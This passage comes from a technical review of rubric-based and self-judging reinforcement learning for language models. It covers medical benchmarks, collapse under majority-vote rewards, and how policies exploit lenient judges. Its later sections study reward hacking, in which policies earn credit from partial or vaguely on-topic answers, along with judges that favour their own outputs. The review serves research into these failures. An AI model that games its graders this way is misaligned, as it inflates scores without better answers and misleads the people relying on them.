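| Fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4B judge, with KL penalty | 21.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 30B judge, with KL penalty | 23.3 |
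| Reinforcement learning, 30B judge, no KL penalty | 29.7 |
| Without criteria specific to the goal | 20.9 |
| Without the general guidelines | 19.8 |

The result with the 4B judge may be the most relevant one for Compute as Teacher. A 4-billion-parameter model improved substantially by training on verdicts from a frozen copy of itself, and a different, much stronger model confirmed the improvement. Goel and colleagues credit the larger judge with the further gain to 23.3, but those runs lasted 200 steps rather than 100, so longer training could also explain it.

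Without the general guidelines, the judge decided only whether a plan addressed each criterion, and performance fell by almost ten points. The simplest yes-or-no criteria are therefore risky, since a plan can address a requirement badly and still pass. Compute as Teacher's judge has no such guidelines, although its instructions tell it to be strict.

Fine-tuning made the model worse. It copied the style of the reference solutions, including their first word, and began to miss requirements stated in the goal. The reference solutions were rather vague summaries and scored only 24.1.

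#### Medicine and other sciences

Goel and colleagues couldn't afford human experts for other fields, so they used three frontier models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, to grade plans in medicine and a range of quantitative sciences. Scores rose by 12–22% in relative terms. A model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals. It also did better than a model trained on preprints when both were tested on recent preprints from across the sciences.

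Training on medical papers is unlikely to teach much about machine learning, so the model more likely learned habits that make any plan look better, such as being thorough and specific. Goel and colleagues accept this reading and describe their training as drawing out abilities the model already had. A less flattering possibility is that the model partly learned what model judges reward in general. On the machine-learning goals, where human verdicts were available, the three models' majority preference agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so the models' verdicts carry some information about what experts want, but not much in any single case.

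### A judge that changes with the policy

Goel and colleagues froze their judge, but Ye and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, had the current policy judge its own answers, so each weight update also changed the judge. Their paper has "self-rewarding" in its title, but the model uses physician-written criteria from HealthBench rather than writing its own.

Qwen3-32B was trained on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset and tested on the 1,000 Hard ones. GPT-4.1 graded the test but took no part in the main training runs, which avoids the overlap between training and test grading in Compute as Teacher.

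| Model | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.147 |
| Trained with a fixed copy as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as judge, temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Trained with itself as judge, temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.462 |

The improvement is far larger than any in Compute as Teacher, and it put a 32-billion-parameter open model above the leading models of 2025 on this test. Most of it doesn't depend on the changing judge, because using a fixed copy as the judge already raised the score to 0.446. The larger model, the physicians' criteria and a much looser length limit probably all contributed.

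The temperature in the table controls how random the judge's output is. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues found that it barely affected how well the model judged. The gap of 0.014 between the two self-judging runs therefore roughly indicates how much scores vary by chance. Both runs beat the fixed judge by about three or four times that gap, which suggests but doesn't prove that self-judging works better.

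Ye and colleagues explain the advantage as a virtuous circle, in which a policy that learns to answer better also learns to judge better. They measured judging by agreement with physicians' verdicts, on which GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Training with the fixed judge raised the model's own score from 0.670 to 0.675. Training therefore didn't damage the model's judgment, but such a small gain is weak support for the explanation. The practical benefit is clearer, since training without a separate judge needed half as many processors and took 25–35% less time per step.

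Answers grew during training until they reached the limit of 6,144 tokens, about eight times the limit Jayalath and colleagues set. Completeness and attention to context improved the most. Communication got worse, as replies became less concise and harder to read. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a model's HealthBench score can rise while its most important advice gets worse, so a score above GPT-5's doesn't establish that the trained model gives better medical advice.

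Self-judging was less dependable with a smaller model. Giving Qwen3-8B extra training in judging, using 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts, raised its score from 0.354 to 0.380, this time with Qwen3-32B as the grader. The same extra training made Qwen3-32B worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that the larger model already judged well enough and that the extra task interfered. The smaller model's training broke down after about 600 steps, when the model started to produce repetitive text.

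The three studies divide the work quite differently:

| Study | Who writes the criteria | Who judges in training | Who grades the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayalath and colleagues | Frozen copy of the policy | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Goel and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick, from published papers | Frozen copy of the policy | Human experts |
| Ye and colleagues | Physicians | The current policy | GPT-4.1 |

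In each case, people or a stronger model supplied either the criteria or the verdicts. Huang and colleagues' self-play method comes closer to needing neither, but its HealthBench gains were much smaller, at under 3 points. The models and methods differ too much to attribute the gap to reduced outside help alone, but the largest gains so far have come with expert criteria.

### What AI companies report

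Companies that train large models have adopted parts of this approach. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists four model families, all from Chinese companies, whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The survey notes that the reports often document these practices only in part.

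The criteria in these systems can be quite general. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues. Kimi K2 has a "Self-Critique Rubric Reward", which Ye and colleagues describe as comparing answers in pairs against a limited set of rubrics. Such a set is closer to Anthropic's constitution than to HealthBench's rubrics.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had the model give itself feedback on open-ended questions, and took a vote over several verdicts to make the feedback more reliable. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, the model scored 87.0 with a single verdict and 89.6 with a vote over six, compared with 86.7 for the best version of GPT-4o. These scores show that the model was a competent judge by the standards of 2024, but they don't measure how much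 its feedback improved the training.

For its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model on hard-to-verify tasks with the policy itself, which judges answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the policy both to answer and to judge, whereas in Ye and colleagues' main runs the policy improved as a judge only as a side effect. DeepSeek still uses what it calls a "minimal set" of human annotations.

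This happens while DeepSeek trains specialist models for different domains, using GRPO. The company then combines them by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. The largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the Llama model in Compute as Teacher, so self-judging is evidently practical at that scale.

DeepSeek credits the method with "highly robust scoring" and better performance from fewer annotations, but includes no measurements in its description of the method, so it is unclear how much the method helps. DeepSeek also says only that it "curates" the rubric data, without specifying whether people, a stronger model or the policy itself wrote the criteria.

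## Shared errors and the point where learning stops

When a rubric is written from a merged answer, the policy can learn from it only what the merged answer contains and the rollouts lack. Jayalath and colleagues checked how much of that difference remained at the end of training by merging the trained policies' rollouts again. The merged answers were only slightly better than the policies' single answers, so the policies had almost nothing left to learn from the pseudo-reference.

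They attribute this to the rollouts becoming more similar. An untrained policy gives varied replies, so one of the eight rollouts may mention an emergency symptom that the other seven omit. Training makes high-reward replies more likely and others less likely, until the rollouts largely repeat one another and synthesis has few gaps to fill. Jayalath and colleagues regard this as a limit on how far their method can improve a model without references.

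However, they infer the convergence from the small gap in scores, which the frozen anchor could also explain. By the end of training, the anchor has to improve on replies from a policy that has overtaken it, and it may fail even if the replies still differ. Comparing answers merged by the anchor with answers merged by the trained policy would help separate the two explanations.

Criteria can also become saturated, the term *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* uses for criteria that every rollout meets. Compute as Teacher's fresh rubrics form what *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes as an implicit curriculum, but they can become more demanding only if the merged answer improves.

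None of this is a problem if the policy has settled on good replies, but it can settle on bad ones in the same way, and the rewards look identical.

### When most rollouts make the same mistake

Suppose six of eight rollouts state the same wrong dose of a medicine and two state the right one. The anchor is instructed to find common themes, so it adopts the majority's dose. It then writes five criteria, one of which requires that dose. All eight rollouts meet the other four.

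| Rollouts | Dose | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Wrong | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| Two | Right | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. Training makes the wrong dose more likely, so next time perhaps seven of the eight rollouts state it, and the one correct rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight state the wrong dose, every reward is 1.0 and learning on this prompt stops.

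A perfectly accurate judge makes this worse, because it always passes the wrong dose and fails the right one. GPT-4o may well give the right dose if asked for it, but here it reports only whether the rollout meets the criterion. A judge that mistakenly passed one of the two correct rollouts would do less damage, because their combined advantage would be about −2.27 instead of −3.46.

Partial credit doesn't help here either. The dose accounts for only a fifth of the reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as under majority voting with rewards of 1 and 0. A rubric of ten criteria would give the same result. Partial credit changes the advantages only when the rollouts also differ on other criteria. If three of the six wrong-dose rollouts missed two other criteria, the correct rollouts' reward would equal the group average and their advantage would be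 zero. Training on that group would no longer discourage the right dose, but it wouldn't favour it.

The example is hypothetical, and an anchor could recognise the mistake, as the model in Farmanfarmaian's experiment often did with a single correct candidate. But that model was given the question, unlike the anchor.

More rollouts can't correct a mistake this common. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two causes of a wrong vote. Either the policy's most probable answer is wrong, or it is right and the sample happened to be unlucky. With only two possible answers, the chance of an unlucky sample is at most

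e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

where m is the number of rollouts and ρ is the probability that a rollout is correct. More rollouts therefore remove bad luck quickly, but when the policy's usual answer is wrong, they also remove good luck. If a policy states the right dose a quarter of the time, nine rollouts produce a correct majority about 5% of the time, and 65 do so less than 0.03% of the time. The paper adds that a policy's own votes generally can't reveal which case applies, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

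### How voting sharpens a model's first preference

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when a model trains on such rewards over many updates. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and unsupervised RLVR replaces the correct answers with a signal that needs no labels. They mostly analyze signals from the model itself, such as a majority vote or its confidence.

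They start from the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the policy at the start of the update. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a rollout, r(y) is its reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Under majority voting, r is 1 for rollouts that give the majority answer and 0 for all others. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then

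new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is correct. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%.

He and colleagues call this *sharpening*, because training concentrates the policy on an answer it already tended to give. They prove that p approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and training works as intended. Real training takes only a partial step towards the ideal policy in each round, so the formula gives the fastest possible rate. They extend the argument to rewards based on confidence, which also strengthen the model's initial tendencies.

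### Early gains and later collapse

To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on about 17,000 maths problems. Training with majority voting initially worked as well as training with the correct answers. Then the rollouts agreed more and more while accuracy on separate test problems fell. He and colleagues tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts across five kinds of reward, but performance eventually declined with nearly every setting. Even the most stable setting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

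They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its confidence in its original answer increased, whether or not that answer was right.

In runs of 600 updates each, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. He and colleagues suggest that a small set lets the model memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the model trained on 512 problems drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

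Wrong votes weren't always harmful, either. When He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the majority vote was nearly always wrong, it still improved on two sets of competition problems. It learned the wrong answers to the training problems, but it also became more likely to give the answers it already favoured on other problems, and many of those were right.

Average accuracy can therefore hide losses on many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models reliably solved 44.5% of problems both before and after training. They newly learned only 0.7%, and their accuracy dropped on 21.6%.

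The damage was worst for Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500. Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of its problems as degraded, although its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They describe degraded problems as "corrupted from correct to incorrect", but if all of these problems had ended up entirely wrong, overall accuracy could be no higher than 46.2%. Either many of them still had some correct answers, or the two figures come from different points in training. The stronger Qwen3-4B was almost unaffected, with 0.8% of problems degraded.

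### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

The sharpening argument treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why 512 problems should be more dangerous than 128. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the difference to parameters that all the problems share.

In a simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. Each problem has its own parameter, and one shared parameter moves all the answers towards + or all towards −. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets a signal from every problem. If half the problems lean each way, those signals cancel. But a chance imbalance moves the shared parameter, which shifts the undecided problems slightly to one side. Their votes then increase the imbalance, so it keeps growing.

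Collapse depends on whether the problems settle on their own answers before the shared bias overwhelms them. More problems means slower settling, which gives the bias longer to grow. Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

Here λ is the strength of the shared influence, δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter, and simulations of the simplified model roughly confirmed this.

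Ding then trained a small Transformer to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. When trained by majority vote without labels, it often ended up giving the same answer to every input. A version built so that the shared influence cancels out never collapsed this way, but adding a shared bias back made it collapse. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in that network.

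The theory is less useful for predicting particular runs. Its best predictor was right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. Ding also didn't test any pretrained language models. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a different rule unrelated to the task.

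### Which results apply to rubrics

He et al. limit their study to tasks with checkable answers and exclude general self-rewarding methods, so applying their results to Compute as Teacher is an inference. The dose example shows that a rubric can produce exactly the same update as a majority vote. It doesn't show how often this happens or that rubric training must eventually collapse.

The frozen anchor is the most important difference because it may still reject outputs that the policy has learned to favour. But it started as the same model, so it probably shares many of the policy's errors. Once all eight rollouts state the wrong dose, the anchor would also have to reject an answer they all agree on, without access to the question.

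The KL penalty is much too weak to prevent this. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Jayalath and colleagues use, a reward gap of 0.2 could multiply the odds of the wrong dose by e^200 under He and colleagues' formula.

Using GPT-4o as an outside judge also prevents a different problem, in which the policy grades its own answers too generously. When Huang and colleagues had a teacher model regrade answers with the same rubrics, the policy's own score was higher than the teacher's on 56% of the answers and lower on 23%. Even with an outside judge, the anchor still determines what the criteria require, and a better judge only enforces them more reliably.

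Ding's argument about shared parameters might apply to habits that many rubrics reward, such as listing more symptoms or advising the patient to see a doctor. Every prompt could strengthen such a habit, while only the few prompts that mention a particular medicine would train the model's knowledge of it. This could explain why answers grow longer under rubric rewards, but nobody has tested this explanation.

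The most direct test of rubrics against a wrong consensus comes from Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on tasks such as judging whether a speaker's sentiment is positive and whether a remark is meant to be funny. These tasks have correct labels, which the researchers withheld during training and used afterwards to check the rewards. They looked at cases in which the policy's consensus picked a wrong answer over a right one, and counted how often each method gave the right answer the higher reward:

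| Reward | Sentiment | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | 41% | 48% |
| Rubrics updated from the rollouts | 37% | 49% |
| Ong and colleagues' method | 51% | 56% |

So the rubrics sometimes corrected the consensus, but less than half the time. Some of the remaining cases may be ties, which do no harm. Neither kind of rubric came from a merged answer, so Compute as Teacher could do better or worse, though probably not much better, since the merged answer is partly a product of the consensus.

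The HealthBench results are more encouraging. Compute as Teacher improved all three models with several thousand training prompts, far more than the 512 at which majority voting went wrong for He and colleagues. Models can therefore make useful gains before any collapse. But Jayalath and colleagues trained different models, and they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, so their results wouldn't show a decline later in training.

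### More varied rollouts and fresher criteria

Jayalath and colleagues suggest more varied sampling or extra rewards for exploration to delay the plateau, but they haven't tested either. More varied answers would give synthesis more material, but would correct a shared mistake only if the right answer appeared more often or the anchor recognised it.

More variety could also do harm. The small Transformer collapsed more often when Ding raised its sampling temperature, which made its answers more random. Ong and colleagues found that increasing the rollouts per question from 4 to 16 under majority voting lowered performance on three of four tasks. On a test of whether an assistant respects a user's stated preferences, 4 rollouts left the model 8.2 points below its starting score and 16 left it 26.5 points below.

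Generating more rubrics has a similar limitation. In *RubricBench* (2026), which compares model-written criteria with human ones, GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Its score rose from 64.5% with two human criteria to 72.7% with eight. More samples from the same model evidently didn't supply the criteria it had missed.

Lin and colleagues try to protect correct minority answers by giving a small reward to any answer with at least a quarter of the votes. With eight rollouts, the two correct doses would qualify, but so would a wrong dose that appeared twice. The method also gives smaller rewards for unstable problems and skips updates for risky ones. Together, these changes raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 points over ordinary majority voting. Like majority voting, the method doesn't work directly on free text.

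Updating the criteria addresses saturation more directly. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu et al., 2026) trains one model to answer questions and to write new criteria based on differences between its current answers. A frozen copy of the initial model screens the criteria for errors, and a separate 120-billion-parameter model grades the answers. Training also rewards the model for writing criteria that distinguish between the answers and for writing rubrics that rank the answers much as its other rubrics do.

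| Training of Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from the initial model | 38.9 |
| Updated rubrics from an untrained writer | 39.5 |
| Updated rubrics from the policy in training | 45.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, graded these results. Most of the gain came from training the model to write the rubrics, and updating them added little by itself. Compute as Teacher also updates its rubrics but never trains the anchor that writes them, so it may be missing much of this benefit.

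These improvements keep the signal useful for longer but don't fix shared errors. A criterion that requires the wrong dose separates six rollouts from two, and several rubrics from the same model could easily all include it. Only screening by the frozen copy could remove it, and that copy may make the same mistake.

### Evidence from outside the policy

An outside source can settle a disagreement without counting votes. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tool checks the calculations in each maths solution, and solutions that pass count for more in the vote. In the dose example, the two correct rollouts would win if each counted for more than three unverified ones. A calculator could catch an arithmetic error, but not a formula that is wrong for the patient. Catching that would require a reliable medical reference, such as the documents that Kwan and colleagues'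 rubric writer reads.

Sometimes the prompt contains the evidence needed to choose between conflicting answers. For each pair of such answers, Ong and colleagues have a frozen copy of the policy write tests that would favour one over the other. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, one test might be whether the speaker's tone matches the words. The same frozen copy then applies the tests to the recording or text, and the answer with the most support gets the reward, regardless of how many rollouts gave it.

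This method beat the best rubric method by 18.9 points on the benchmark of stated preferences, where the earlier conversation usually contains the evidence. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, writing new tests throughout training gave 77.8%, compared with 46.6% for keeping the original tests. A similar check could have caught the invented findings in the stroke note from Compute as Teacher, because the clinician's dictation was in the prompt. It wouldn't help verify a dose that the prompt doesn't state.

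A model can even supply its own evidence when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. He and colleagues trained small models on puzzles about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model verify its own solutions. The policy began to exploit its verifier at around step 200, but the rewards then became more accurate again and performance kept rising. Anyone can check these solutions by doing the arithmetic, whereas checking a dose mostly requires already knowing the right one.

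### Knowing when to stop

If collapse comes late, stopping early keeps most of the gain, but this requires knowing when to stop. He and colleagues propose the "Model Collapse Step", the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give. Models that reached this point later tended to gain more from subsequent training with correct answers. He and colleagues say the measure needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the true one, so computing the measure as defined does need them.

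Lin and colleagues' *flip rate* avoids this requirement. It is the share of problems on which the winning answer changes from one step to the next. In their runs, it rose while several answers were competing and fell as one took over, before accuracy visibly dropped. It also falls when the model settles on the right answer, so a drop is a reason to check the model, not proof of failure.

For rubric training, the gap between the merged answers and the policy's own answers could serve a similar purpose. A shrinking gap would show that the signal is running out, but not whether the policy has converged on good advice. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model's verdicts to choose their checkpoint. For medical advice, physicians could grade a small, fixed set of replies at intervals, which would take far less of their time than writing a rubric for every training prompt.

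## How judges err and how training exploits their errors

In the wrong-dose example, the judge applied every criterion correctly and training still went wrong. Real judges also misapply criteria. Random mistakes do limited damage because, over many groups, they help good and bad rollouts about equally. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the policy can learn to exploit them.

### Agreement with physicians

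HealthBench includes a test for judges. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, describes the test as 29,511 pairs of a reply and a general criterion, each judged by two to five physicians.

The usual score on this test is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". F1 for "met" is high only if physicians agree with most of the judge's "met" verdicts and the judge finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met. F1 for "not met" works the same way. If physicians marked 70% of the criteria as met, a judge that always answered "met" would be right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41.

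Agnoli and colleagues retested GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge, on a sample of 3,000 pairs and got 0.707, close to the 0.709 OpenAI reported. *MeditronFO* reports 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians measured against colleagues who graded the same reply. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, found that physicians scored higher than the judges on 52 of the conversations, at 0.728 against 0.667 to 0.674. A good judge therefore seems about as reliable as another physician.

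A more capable model doesn't necessarily judge more like a physician. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares five large models on the same test. GPT-5 scored 0.64, below the open model Qwen 3 235B at 0.68.

Physicians' judgments are also noisy. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' verdicts on the same 78 cases led to scores that differed by 0.235 on average. Averaging over hundreds of test conversations removes much of this noise, but a training reward is the score of a single rollout. HealthBench's test also covers only 34 general criteria, so its results may not apply to long, specific criteria like those in the tuberculosis rubric.

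### Agreement with stronger judges

Training needs many verdicts, so researchers often choose a cheap judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses. They had several models use ready-made rubrics to grade Qwen2.5-7B's replies to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, then compared each model's verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

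| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The error rates are shares of all verdicts, which makes the weaker judges look better than they are. In a separate medical measurement, the panel found that the untrained policy met about 30% of the criteria by weight. If that also held here, Qwen3-30B-A3B would have wrongly passed about half of the unmet criteria, and GPT-4o-mini about one in seven. Goel and colleagues also found small judges too lenient.

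The panel isn't ground truth, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. In medicine, the panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. This supports the ranking of the two training judges, but the gap between them is much smaller than in the table. GPT-OSS-120B also matched the experts as closely as the panel members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel may not always be right.

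Compute as Teacher's judge checks each criterion in a separate call, which takes more compute than giving all the verdicts on a reply in one call, as these judges did. Switching these judges to separate calls changed their agreement with the medical experts' labels by less than 1.5 points. However, *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on instruction following, found that separate calls were more accurate and that explicit reasoning before the verdict also helped. GPT-4o, the judge in Compute as Teacher, still struggled with RubricEval's hard cases.

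### Judges that favour their own answers

Several methods have the policy, or a frozen copy of it, judge its own rollouts. Pombal and colleagues tested whether models are more lenient with their own answers. They mostly used tasks on which a program can settle every criterion, such as an instruction to use no commas or a unit test for code. Twelve models answered the tasks and also graded the answers. For each judge, the researchers calculated:

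self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that it passes / average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of those from models outside its family has a ratio of 1.5.

On instruction following, most ratios were slightly above 1, and the difference was statistically clear for just two judges. On code, six of the twelve judges were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but its verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall, so that ratio compares two small error rates. Its own failures were probably also harder to spot, but when the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty, its ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group.

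No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so the study used the majority vote of five judges instead. The models tested included two from Compute as Teacher, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Of these two, only Gemma favoured itself, with a self-preference ratio of 1.16 compared with Qwen's 0.96. After correction for each judge's general leniency, Gemma scored itself about 11 points too high out of 100, and GPT-5 scored itself between 4 and 5 points too high.

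Self-preference would badly distort a ranking of models, but it needn't distort GRPO. Every rollout in a group comes from the same policy, and GRPO cancels any bonus they all share. Self-preference does harm only when it favours some of the policy's rollouts over others.

There is some evidence that judges favour answers they recognise as their own. On code, the judges' combined ratio was 1.88 for answers they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. A self-judging policy might therefore receive higher rewards for answers in its most recognisable style, whatever their quality. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they haven't tested this in training.

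Taking a majority vote of several judges can reduce errors, but it can't remove mistakes that the judges share. A vote of five judges, each from a different family, cut GPT-5's ratio on code from 20 to about 4. On instruction following, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The judges do share some mistakes, because on criteria that every model's answer had failed, they still agreed more often than chance about which ones to pass. Using five judges also takes five times as many calls, and judging is already one of the slowest parts of training.

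### A smaller judge for Compute as Teacher

Jayalath and colleagues tested the effect of the judge's size by training Llama 3.1 8B with two judges. The policy scored 0.48 on HealthBench when Llama 3.1 8B judged its rollouts, and 0.54 when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama 3 70B graded both tests.

With the smaller judge, the policy, anchor and judge all started as the same model, so no stronger model contributed to the rewards. This is the closest Compute as Teacher comes to having a model learn entirely from itself. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the policy improved. Llama's earlier scores, 0.29 before training and 0.38 after, can't be used to measure that improvement because they came from GPT-4o, which is evidently a stricter grader.

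The difference of 0.06 is probably real, but it may overstate the benefit of a better judge, because the 70B judge and the grader are closely related and may make similar mistakes.

### What a policy learns from a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues next measured what happens to these errors during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in medicine and in science, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel graded the policy's replies to the same 300 test questions.

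A rising reward can come from better replies or from more wrong passes. To separate the two, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just started to pass, meaning it had failed them 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly passed criteria

If the judge newly passes four criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject the same one, the exploitation rate is 25%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

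| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Random errors by the judge inflate the exploitation rate, which makes its level hard to interpret. The 39% at the first check, for example, doesn't mean that the policy had already learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini. Suppose a policy isn't learning and meets the same 30 of 100 criteria at every check. Each time, the judge passes those 30 and wrongly passes a random 10 of the other 70. Eight or nine of the wrong passes are new at each check and none of the correct ones are, so the exploitation rate is 100%.

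The rise is better evidence, although it could partly reflect a slowdown in real improvement. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the score it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score went from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Random errors alone wouldn't keep widening the gap between the two scores. Goel and colleagues saw a similar divergence between their Qwen judge and Claude.

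HealthBench provides a separate check, since the researchers used neither its criteria nor its GPT-4.1 grader in training:

| Step | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The paper reports that the late decline under GPT-4o-mini erased 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores imply about 19%. Either way, the policy kept most of its improvement. The weak judge did more harm by limiting progress, since the gain at step 450 was about 60% greater with GPT-OSS-120B.

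Larger policies exploited the weak judge to a similar extent. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger models wrote better replies.

A policy can learn to mislead even a strong judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before giving a verdict train better policies than judges that don't. This depended on training the judges on the reasoning of an even stronger judge. Given enough training, a Llama 3.1 8B policy still learned patterns that fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, both much more capable models.

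### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the training judge passed a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. They fell into three groups of similar size. The criteria below come from the paper, and the replies are invented illustrations:

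| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Reply that a judge might wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood | Explains the increase but not the dilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Advises consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action | Warns that the symptoms can be serious but never mentions a provider |
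| Accepting something on roughly the right topic | 29.4% | Explains that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions | Describes venous dermatitis and eczema without comparing them |

Over a third of the judge's wrong passes were for incomplete answers, even though its instructions were to fail a criterion if any part was missing. The long criteria in the tuberculosis rubric seem especially prone to this error. Splitting long criteria should help, although the study didn't test this.

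GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. So a stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. But one pair of models described and sorted every case, which may have hidden some differences.

All three mistakes make it easier for a policy to earn credit by mentioning a subject than by saying something precise about it. For example, if a judge credits a reply with advising a visit to the doctor when it only calls the symptoms serious, training does little to teach the policy to give that advice.

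### Adding a known bias to the judge

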